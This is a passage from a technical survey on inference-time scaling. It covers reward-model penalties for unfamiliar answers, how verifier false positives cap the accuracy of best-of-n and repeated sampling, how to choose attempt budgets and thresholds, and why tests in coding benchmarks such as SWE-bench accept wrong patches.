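Ensembles also take more compute, both to train five reward models and to score each answer with all five. Coste and colleagues consider the added compute relatively small, because training only means fine-tuning copies of an existing model, whereas Yu and colleagues consider it prohibitive for practical use. The worst-case rule also rejects a good but unusual answer if even one member scores it too low.

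### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The caution method detects unfamiliar answers using a single reward model. It adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers reward an agent for reaching states that a trained predictor gets wrong, because the errors indicate that the states are new. Yu and colleagues instead penalize answers with large prediction errors, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text.

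The method works as follows.

1. Take an intermediate layer of the reward model. For any prompt and answer, this layer produces a list of numbers, its internal representation of the text.
2. Train a small predictor network to reproduce those numbers, using ordinary answers sampled from the reference policy. This needs prompts but no human labels.
3. At inference, draw n answers and measure the predictor's squared error on each.
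4. Standardize the rewards and the errors so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a separate set of answers.
5. Return the answer with the highest value of (1 − w) × reward − w × error, where w sets the weight of the penalty.

Computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring the answer again, and the two can run in parallel.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the reference policy, OASST as the main reward model and n up to 512. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also applied it to MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent.

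| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The peak columns show the comparison with best-of-n at a tuned n. On GSM8K, caution's peak was 3.3 points higher than that of best-of-n, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. Among these remedies, this is the clearest gain over the stronger baseline of a tuned n. Yu and colleagues also report a 15.5% improvement, but that figure compares caution at its peak with best-of-n at n = 512. On the other two tasks, reward and penalty together peaked only about one point higher than reward alone, and the intervals overlapped.

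Caution greatly reduced the decline at large n, but accuracy on GSM8K still fell by 1.5 points between its peak and n = 512.

Surprisingly, ignoring the reward model worked best on both tasks outside the predictor's training data. This result reflects the poor quality of the reward model, OASST, as much as the effect of the penalty. Best-of-n with OASST also lost accuracy in Huang and colleagues' tests, and on BigBench-Hard the answer OASST scored highest out of 512 was almost never correct. The results therefore don't show how much the penalty would help with a good reward model.

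Part of the benefit may also come from penalizing bad formatting. The GSM8K prompt specified a format for the final number. In one example, OASST ranked a wordy, wrong solution that didn't follow this format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first. The predictor had been trained on many properly formatted answers, so answers without the format counted as unfamiliar. A simple format check might have removed some of the same bad answers with almost no computation.

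The predictor's training target affected the results. When Yu and colleagues trained it to imitate a random network instead of the reward model, the highest peak accuracy on GSM8K was 78.7%, slightly below the 78.9% for reward alone in those runs. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's layer with about half the error of the small ones, but their peak accuracy was lower, at about 80% instead of 82%. If a predictor also reproduces unfamiliar answers well, its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

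The researchers also proved that caution beats best-of-n by a margin that grows with √(ln n). The proof assumes that answers follow a Gaussian distribution and that the reward model is wrong only about irrelevant features, so penalizing unfamiliarity can't remove anything valuable.

Good answers can be unfamiliar. On GSM8K the best-performing weight was w = 0.8, at which an answer whose prediction error is one standard deviation above average needs a reward four standard deviations higher to compensate. This probably does little harm on school word problems, where most correct solutions look alike. On a task where the best solution uses an unusual method, the penalty could reject the very answer that a large n was used to find. An engineer can check for this by labelling the high-scoring answers that the penalty rejects.

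## Calculating the accuracy ceiling set by false positives

When a program returns the first answer that passes a verifier, false positives set a ceiling on its accuracy. For a single task, the ceiling depends on three numbers:

- p, the chance that one sample from the reference policy is correct;
- τ, the true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts;
- f, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

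### The ceiling for one task

Suppose p is 0.1, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, so τ = 1 and f = 0.05. Out of 1,000 samples, about 100 are correct and all of them pass. Of the 900 wrong answers, 45 pass. An accepted answer is therefore correct 100 times out of 145, or 69% of the time. In general,

accuracy of an accepted answer = τp / (τp + f(1−p))

The numerator is the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and the denominator is the chance that it is accepted. The formula does not contain n because samples are independent. If nine samples are rejected and the tenth passes, the tenth is correct 69% of the time, just as the first would have been if it had passed. Drawing more samples only raises the chance that at least one passes.

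| p | f | Correct answers accepted per 1,000 samples | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

The same verifier does far worse on the harder task, because there are many more wrong answers for each correct one. Cutting the false positive rate f by a factor of ten almost makes up for this.

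The calculation is easier with odds. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f, which is 20 in the first example. At p = 0.01 the odds are 1 to 99, and they become 20 to 99. Reaching 90% accuracy, or odds of 9 to 1, would require a τ/f of 891 on this task, so the verifier could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers.

Some real verifiers have high false positive rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language model judges on competition mathematics. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, keeping only the accepted answers would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 1.8, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 65%.

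Because the ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio τ/f, rejecting half of the correct answers lowers it as much as accepting twice as many wrong ones. In the first example, either change lowers the ceiling from 69% to 53%. Stroebl and colleagues point out that rejecting correct answers is less of a problem for a proof checker, since the program can keep sampling until a correct proof passes. This works because a proof checker's f is zero, so the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero. When f is positive, each extra attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

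The difference τ − f, known as Youden's index, is a common summary of a classifier's quality. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to express the accuracy lost to an imperfect verifier, but the formula also includes the overall acceptance rate. The index can be misleading by itself. At p = 0.01, a verifier with τ = 1 and f = 0.1 has an index of 0.9 and a ceiling of 9%, while one with τ = 0.5 and f = 0.001 has an index of 0.499 and a ceiling of 83%.

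### Success with a limited number of samples

Write s for the chance that a sample passes, τp + f(1−p). At least one of n samples passes with probability 1 − (1−s)^n, so the chance of returning a correct answer is

success = (τp/s) × (1 − (1−s)^n)

The formula counts returning nothing as a failure. Iyengar proves that it also holds if the program draws all n samples and picks one of the accepted answers at random. A random pick is equivalent to shuffling the samples and taking the first one that passes.

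The next table shows the chance of success for a task with p = 0.01 and τ = 1. With a perfect verifier, this chance would equal coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct.

| n | Coverage | Success, f = 0.05 | Success, f = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 16.8% | 65.5% |
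| 1,000 | 99.996% | 16.8% | 66.9% |

At n = 4, both verifiers look almost perfect. Iyengar shows that false positives can lower the success rate by at most n × f, because they matter only when at least one wrong answer passes. A trial with a few samples per task can therefore hide a very low ceiling.

The average number of samples until one passes is 1/s. In this example it is 100 for a perfect verifier, 67 for f = 0.005 and 17 for f = 0.05. Sampling stops soonest with the worst verifier, so a quick acceptance on a hard task is a reason to suspect a false positive.

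The formula is exact for independent samples. It does not apply to an agent that reads the test results and revises its last attempt, because both p and f can then change from one attempt to the next.

### Averaging over many tasks

The ceiling for a set of tasks is the average of the ceilings for each task. To approximate Llama 3.1 8B on short programming tasks, Stroebl and colleagues use a model in which 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The verifier has τ = 1 and f = 0.25. The ceiling is 96% for easy tasks and 37% for hard ones, which averages to 72%. Putting the average p of 0.56 into the formula gives 84%, which is too high.

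The 84% figure is the accuracy of accepted answers when each task gets one attempt, and most of those answers come from easy tasks. With more attempts, hard tasks produce accepted answers too, so overall accuracy falls towards 72% even though accuracy on each task stays constant. In their experiments, the share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. More attempts also raise the share of tasks answered correctly, from 56% to 72% in this model, so whether to continue depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

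The false positive rate also varies between tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs generated for CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, against the public tests and then the full test set. For most problems, no wrong programs passed the public tests, but for a few problems many did, which an average f would hide.

### Coverage and accuracy after selection

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurements of coverage, based on up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000.

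They then tried to pick the correct answers without an answer key, using a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The accuracy of all three levelled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%, while coverage rose by more than 15 points.

Voting levels off because it returns the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If 5% of a model's samples reach the correct answer and 20% agree on the same wrong one, more samples only make the vote more certain to return the wrong answer. In most of the problems that coverage gains at large n, a wrong answer outnumbers the correct one in this way, because correct answers are rare.

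Coverage depends on how difficulty varies across problems. Iyengar calculates that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves these 128 MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

A weak model can also have high coverage. Pythia-160M, a very small model, answered 0.27% of MATH problems correctly in one attempt, but its coverage with 10,000 attempts was 57%. Turning that coverage into accuracy would require an extremely accurate verifier. For a problem with p = 0.27%, the accuracy ceiling is 21% even if the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong answers.

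The 2024 plateau applies to those selection methods, and better ones can be much more accurate on some tasks. In data that Iyengar reanalysed, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500 for n between 4 and 64. But on graduate-level science questions, the same method reached only about 43%, while using a single judge call to accept or reject answers reached 46% to 49%.

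When tests or proof checkers were available, Brown and colleagues treated coverage as the success rate. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. But the same tests selected and graded the solutions, so a faulty fix that passed them counted as a success.

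The researchers found other faults in the tests. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave inconsistent results when rerun on the same solution. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected at least one solution the dataset listed as correct. Some of these problems allowed several valid outputs, but the tests accepted only one.

### Weak and strong models on programming tasks

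Measuring false positives requires a stricter check than the one used for selection. Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and a program that passed them but failed the extended tests was a false positive.

They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval, and 1,000 from Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing program. On MBPP, they drew at least 50 per task. They excluded tasks with apparently faulty tests, such as those where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

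With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy would equal the share of its programs that are correct among those that pass the original tests. This estimated ceiling rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single attempt across several model families, including Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models.

A weaker model can't catch up with a stronger one through resampling if

strong model's single-attempt accuracy > weak model's accuracy among accepted answers

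Several models had an accuracy ceiling below the accuracy GPT-4o achieved with one attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match it.

The ceiling formula gives the false positive rate f that a verifier needs for a weak model to match a stronger one. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time on some task and the verifier accepts every correct answer. A weak model with single-attempt accuracy p = 0.3 can match it if f is below 4.8%. At p = 0.05, f has to be below 0.6%. With a perfect verifier, any model that is sometimes right can match the strong one given enough samples, which is why Brown and colleagues could report that weaker models overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt results.

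Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. The results for the weakest models are somewhat uncertain, because on some tasks none of their programs passed, so the ceiling could not be estimated.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

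Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the ceiling, not f. That share and f can move in opposite directions as models improve.

Iyengar calculated f from the same HumanEval data. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, f correlated almost perfectly with ability. This result differs from the earlier finding, although he describes it as a replication. f may rise with ability because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which simple tests catch less often.

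A strong model still has the higher ceiling because it makes so few mistakes. The next table uses the measured values of f and invented values of p.

| Model | p | f | Correct programs accepted per 1,000 | Wrong programs accepted per 1,000 | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 1.5% | 100 | 13.5 | 12% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 31% | 900 | 31 | 3% |

So f depends on both the verifier and the model. An engineer who switches to a stronger model has to measure f again, because the old value may be far too low.

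### What the false positives looked like

Stroebl and colleagues read ten randomly chosen false positives and found several kinds of error.

- Logical errors. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. The program also rounded each number down to an integer, and the original tests contained only integers.
- Unusual inputs. Some programs failed when given an empty list.
- Slow code. One program passed on small inputs but ran out of time on large ones.

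Not all of these are clearly mistakes. Some task descriptions don't specify what to do with an empty list, so a program can fail the extended tests by making a different but reasonable choice.

The false positives were also worse in ways that tests don't measure. When the prompt asked for a particular naming style, a maximum line length or a comment on each line, programs that passed only the original tests followed these instructions less often than correct programs did. This held for every model tested.

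The inequality is simple arithmetic and applies to any verifier with false positives. The finding about which models fall below the line is much narrower, because it covers only models from 2024 or earlier and short Python tasks that some of those models may have seen in training. People wrote the original tests, but a deployed system often relies on tests written by a model. Model-written tests could accept more incorrect programs. They could also reject correct ones, which the HumanEval and MBPP tests did not do on the tasks included.

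### Correct answers with wrong reasoning

In mathematics, an answer key seems to rule out false positives. It does if only the final answer matters. But if the user wants a valid solution, checking the final answer is an imperfect verifier, because a flawed argument can end in the right number. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. They counted a solution as a false positive if its final answer was right but its reasoning contained one of four faults:

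- a missing step that the argument needs;
- a logical error, such as an unjustified assumption;
- a miscalculation;
- a misunderstanding of a concept or of the problem.

For example, one model gave ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.32 instead of about 3.85 but still reached the right final answer. Another solution to a competition problem had no intermediate calculations.

The experiments tested Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models on 100 problems from MATH, 90 from the American AIME competition, and 100 olympiad problems. As n grew, accuracy usually rose under both human grading and answer-key grading, but the gap between the two remained. False positives made up a larger share of the apparently correct answers on harder problems. General-purpose models produced more of them than models specialized in mathematics, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower share on AIME than the 70-billion-parameter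 Llama model.

False positives inflated coverage more than best-of-n accuracy. On AIME, coverage measured against the answer key was far above the accuracy of best-of-n with a strong reward model, but much of this gap disappeared when people checked the reasoning. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample has the right final answer, so one lucky guess is enough. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

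The results on easy problems are more reassuring. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with apparently correct answers to GSM8K school word problems and judged the reasoning valid in 96. Three of the other nine matched a wrong answer key. Both studies are small, and Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length. Their strict definition also counts solutions that skip a step, which may have been correct but badly explained. False positives do little harm to someone who needs only the final answer. They matter more for proofs and for training data, where a model may learn to imitate the bad argument.

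Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o all did poorly at finding these false positives when compared with the human checks, although newer models may do better.

### How a threshold moves the ceiling

If a verifier gives scores, raising the acceptance threshold lowers both f and τ. The ceiling rises if f falls by a larger factor than τ does.

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse this with the ROC curve, which plots τ against f for every threshold. The ratio τ/f is the slope of the line from the origin to the point for the chosen threshold, and a steeper line means a higher ceiling.

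In this invented example, p is 0.1 and scores are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The last column adds a fault that gives one wrong answer in 1,000 an extremely high score.

| Threshold | τ | f | Average samples until one passes | Ceiling | Ceiling with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 4 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 14 | 71% | 70% |
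| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 59 | 93% | 88% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 430 | 99% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.00003% | 7,400 | 99.8% | 13% |

Without the fault, a stricter threshold always raises the ceiling, although the number of samples needed grows quickly. The fault keeps f from falling below 0.1% while τ continues to fall, so the ceiling peaks near a threshold of 3 and then falls sharply.

For very strict thresholds, the result depends on the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. If that slope is m, Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy approaches

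mp / (mp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and m = 20, the limit is 69%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, a high enough threshold makes accuracy 100%. Yano and colleagues derive the limit from the distributions of scores. For Gaussian scores, it is 0% if wrong answers have the wider spread and 100% if correct answers do. If the spreads are equal, it is 100% when correct answers have the higher mean, as in the example without the fault.

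Best-of-n approaches the same accuracy limit as n grows. Dorner and colleagues prove under weak assumptions that stopping at a threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. However, stopping at a threshold makes it harder to draw samples in parallel, and the engineer controls their number only indirectly.

They also prove that results at low thresholds can't predict the limit. In the example, the two ceilings are almost identical at thresholds of 1 and 2 but 87 points apart at 5. Even if the ROC curve bends steadily downwards, which rules out a collapse like this one, the early results usually fit both no further improvement and eventual perfect accuracy. On one GSM8K problem with answers from Qwen3-1.7B, different verifiers gave similar accuracy at first and then diverged. To learn how a strict threshold will perform, an engineer has to label answers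 that score above it.

The best threshold also depends on n. With a single attempt, success is τp, so any threshold that rejects some correct answers lowers it. Iyengar studied a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues, with a language model scoring each fix. A threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%. His planning method, which chooses settings from a small labelled sample, used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

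A threshold tuned for one model may not suit another. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the 70B model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models. The 70B model's scores were higher overall, and the separate thresholds corrected for that. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust, so reducing its false positives means writing better tests.

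## Deciding how many attempts to allow and when to improve the verifier

Allowing more attempts lowers the average reliability of accepted answers across a mix of tasks, even though it doesn't change their reliability on any one task. Easy tasks usually produce an accepted answer within a few attempts, so most later attempts go to hard tasks, where a larger share of accepted answers are wrong. If wrong answers do harm, the program should limit the number of attempts.

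### A mix of easy and hard tasks

Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.8, and half are hard, with p = 0.01. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, so τ = 1 and f = 0.05. An accepted answer is then correct 99% of the time on an easy task and 17% of the time on a hard one. The verifier accepts the first attempt on 81% of the easy tasks but only 6% of the hard ones. Hard tasks therefore make up 83% of the tasks that need a second attempt and 96% of those that need a third.

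In the next table, a correct answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a false positive scores minus the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 4, one false positive cancels out four correct answers.

| n | Tasks with a correct answer | Tasks with a false positive | False positives among accepted answers | Net value per task, ratio 1 | Net value per task, ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 3.0% | 7% | 0.375 | 0.286 |
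| 2 | 48.6% | 5.4% | 10% | 0.432 | 0.270 |
| 5 | 51.6% | 11.6% | 18% | 0.400 | 0.052 |
| 16 | 54.6% | 26.6% | 33% | 0.280 | −0.519 |
| No limit | 57.8% | 42.2% | 42% | 0.156 | −1.111 |

If a false positive does as much harm as a correct answer does good, net value peaks at 0.432 with n = 2 and then falls to 0.156. The third attempt adds 0.019 correct answers per task but 0.022 wrong ones. If a false positive does 4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a single attempt is best. Above about 14 times, it is best not to attempt any task.

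A program that knew each task's p would not need a limit on n. If compute is free and c is the cost ratio, an attempt is worth making when τp is greater than cf(1−p), which means

p > cf / (τ + cf)

In the example, this threshold is 4.8% for c = 1 and 17% for c = 4. The program should keep sampling until something passes if the task is above the threshold, and shouldn't sample at all if it is below. A limit on n helps only because the program can't identify the kind of task in advance, and each rejection is evidence that the task is hard.

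### The cost experiment on programming tasks

Stroebl and colleagues measured the same effect with their HumanEval programs, using 200 per task from each model. A correct program earned a reward of 1, a false positive received a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and finding no passing program earned 0. They shuffled the order of the samples 1,000 times and averaged the reward at each n up to 200.

At a cost ratio of 4, the best n was 5 or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. At high enough ratios, the best n was zero because even the first attempt lost value on average. These results leave out the cost of compute, which would only lower the best n.

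The effect was much weaker for some models. The share of false positives rose steeply with n for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. The best n for those two families was much higher, especially at low cost ratios. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. For GPT-4o the curves were nearly flat because most tasks were easy for it.

The experiment shows that the best n can be very small, but its exact values apply only to the models and tests used. The right cost ratio also depends on the use. A subtle bug in a security-sensitive program may do far more harm than a correct program does good, whereas a programmer who reviews every suggestion loses only a little time to a wrong one.

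### More samples, another model or another verdict

The simplest way to use spare compute is to draw more samples, which helps if correct answers are rare and the verifier seldom accepts wrong ones. In the mixed example, going from n = 2 to unlimited sampling raises the share of tasks with a correct answer by only 9 points but the share with a false positive by 37.

Adding a second model helps if it does better on the tasks that the first model still fails. If the second model solved the hard tasks 10% of the time, 69% of its accepted answers on them would be correct. But models often fail on the same tasks. Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80, and that there were 38 problems that both models solved less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models raised success by 1.6 points, compared with the roughly 5 points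 expected if their failures had been independent.

Taking the majority of several verdicts from a model judge may not reduce false positives, because the errors are not independent. A judge that accepts a wrong answer once will often accept it again, and other judges may accept it too. For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers on every call and the other 10% on none. It accepts 60% of wrong answers on three calls out of four, and the rest on one call in 20. A single call then accepts 47% of the wrong answers, while the majority of a very large number of calls accepts 60%. With p = 0.4, taking the majority lowers the accuracy ceiling from 56% to 50%.

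In general, taking the majority verdict of several calls lowers the ceiling if it raises f by a larger factor than it raises τ. Iyengar checked this on his eight judges' verdicts by taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges.

| Benchmark | Change in f | Change in τ | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | × 1.05 | × 1.03 | −0.3 to +0.1 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | × 0.75 | × 1.07 | +1.2 points at n = 4, +4.8 at n = 64 |

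On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the extra judge calls didn't help, but on GPQA they were worthwhile. An engineer can find out which case applies by collecting repeated verdicts on a small set of labelled answers.

Iyengar's planning method makes all these choices together. It uses a labelled pilot, typically with 32 samples per task, to estimate how difficulty varies, how often the models fail together and how the verifier errs. It then calculates the chance of success for every setting within the budget. In each test on tasks held out from the pilot, at least one version of the planner came within 0.8 points of the best setting, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because the smallest budgets were too small for even one of its answers.

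These results support running a pilot instead of relying on a rule of thumb. But the planner treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. An engineer for whom false positives are more harmful than no answer has to subtract a penalty for them before comparing settings, and will often choose a smaller n or a stricter verifier.

### Giving up on a task

When tasks share a budget, attempts saved on one can go to another. A common approach is to give harder tasks more attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on allocating inference compute and found at least 13 that give the hardest tasks the most.

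This can waste most of the budget. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that the task is first solved on attempt k + 1 is p(1−p)^k. On attempt 16, this chance is highest for tasks with p = 1/16 and almost zero for tasks the model can't solve. When Bae tested such rules with attempts fixed in advance, the best one achieved at least half of the possible improvement over equal allocation on workloads that averaged four or more expected successes per task, but at most 13% on workloads that averaged 1.5 or fewer.

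If a verifier can confirm success, the program can choose which unsolved task to try next after each attempt. Bae's default is to take turns among the unsolved tasks. Doing better requires information about which ones are solvable, such as a related model's past results on the same tasks. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value of p for each task, based on the information available so far, and attempts the task with the highest draw. Starting from past results, it raised the share of MATH problems solved by a very small model from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. Without past results, neither Thompson sampling nor the other policies tested did noticeably better than taking turns. Difficulty ratings from strong language models that were given only the problem text added at most 1.7 points on the hardest workloads.

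False positives greatly reduced the improvement. For the same small model, it fell from 11.1 points with a perfect verifier to 6.7 at f = 2% and 0.6 at f = 5%. At f = 5%, the verifier has a 56% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 16 attempts at a task the model can't solve. The program then stops working on that task, and the remaining attempts go to other tasks under any policy. Rejecting 20% of correct answers hardly affected the improvement.

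Bae counts only correct answers, so when false positives do harm, these figures understate the benefit of giving up. If a program keeps trying an unsolvable task instead of abandoning it, the verifier may eventually accept a wrong answer.

### When a better verifier is worth more than more samples

In the mixed example with a cost ratio of 1, lowering f from 5% to 0.5% increases net value at n = 2 from 0.432 to 0.484. More importantly, it makes further sampling worthwhile, because the threshold for p drops to 0.5%, below the hard tasks' 1%. Net value reaches 0.60 at n = 64 and approaches 0.67 as n grows. With the original verifier, net value is at most 0.432 for any n.

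The most useful addition is a check that makes different errors from the existing one. If two checks each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, requiring an answer to pass both lowers f to 0.25%. If both accept the same wrong answers, f stays at 5%.

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) combines two such checks for mathematics. A small language model writes code that recomputes the calculations in each solution, and solutions that fail are discarded. A reward model then ranks the rest. *T1* reports that a 1-billion-parameter model made many mistakes when it checked longer sums by itself, and that letting it run code removed most of this weakness. With this method, Llama 3.2 1B outperformed Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. The reward model is still needed because the code filter can't catch a solution that calculates correctly from a wrong equation.

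Making the threshold stricter takes less work than adding a new check, but it may reject too many correct answers. Bae set thresholds for several reward models so that they accepted about 1% of wrong answers to difficult mathematics and science problems. At those thresholds, the models accepted only 2% to 15% of the correct answers.

### Proof checkers and the errors that remain

A formal proof checker's f is close to zero, so false positives no longer limit n, and the choice of n depends on how much compute a proof is worth. Extra attempts can still use more compute than they are worth. Suppose p = 1% for half the theorems and the model cannot prove the other half. After 200 failed attempts at a theorem, the chance that the model can prove it has fallen from 50% to 12%, and the next attempt has about a 0.1% chance of success.

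How attempts are divided among problems can also matter with a proof checker. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal proofs, Bae found that giving each problem an attempt in turn solved 40% of them, at an average of 16 attempts per problem. Compared with that method, using a stronger model's past results raised the solve rate by 2 percentage points, and a rule that gave harder problems more attempts lowered it by 4.

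The main remaining source of error is the statement given to the checker. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it does not check whether the statement expresses what the user meant. For instance, if the statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. Formal specifications for programs have the same problem. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

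Repeated sampling makes such mistakes more likely to matter, because a flawed statement is often easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose a model translates the user's theorem into formal language again on each attempt. It gets 5% of the translations wrong in a way that makes them trivial to prove, and it proves a correct translation 1% of the time. Then 84% of the accepted proofs prove the wrong statement. It is safer to use the same formal statement for every attempt and have someone review it before sampling begins. Reviewers should also check which axioms the proof uses, since a proof can assume what it was supposed to show.

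### Wrong patches that pass coding benchmarks

Most software has no formal specification, and its tests are much weaker than a proof checker. For example, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench checks a patch (a proposed code change) by running only the test files that developers changed in the original fix. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something those files don't cover.

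Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of an early agent's patches were wrong but passed. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and found that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which the test for a curve-fitting function covered missing values only when they occurred in both inputs, and an incorrect patch passed.

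Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched harder for weaknesses. They generated tests for code that the original tests didn't reach. They then had a language model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and generated more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

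The errors can be small. In one task, a database function needed to convert passwords to text before passing them on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

If the stricter tests are right, 37.8% of the top agent's patches were wrong, and 16.6% were wrong but passed the original tests. That implies an f of about 44%, averaged over tasks. The real f could be lower, because some of the new tests may reject patches that solve the issue in a different, valid way. The researchers tried to find and relax such tests, but relied on language models to judge which patches were equivalent. The real f could also be higher, since even the stricter tests can miss errors.

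A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Agents score much lower on SWE-bench Pro, but Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for a similar share of the 150 tasks they sampled from it.

Agents in real use usually have to write their own tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones, on 619 tasks. Fine-tuning on selected examples of test writing roughly tripled a model's score, so the verifier can be improved. But the benchmark counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, so it doesn't detect errors that those tests miss.

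### Selecting among coding agents' attempts

For a coding agent, one sample is a complete attempt at a task, often called a rollout, in which the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands. Choosing among finished rollouts can work well with a good scorer. *SWE-World* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter scorer that predicts test results. Best-of-8 with this scorer raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two other scorers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with the same rollouts, and results with one of them stopped improving at about n = 5.

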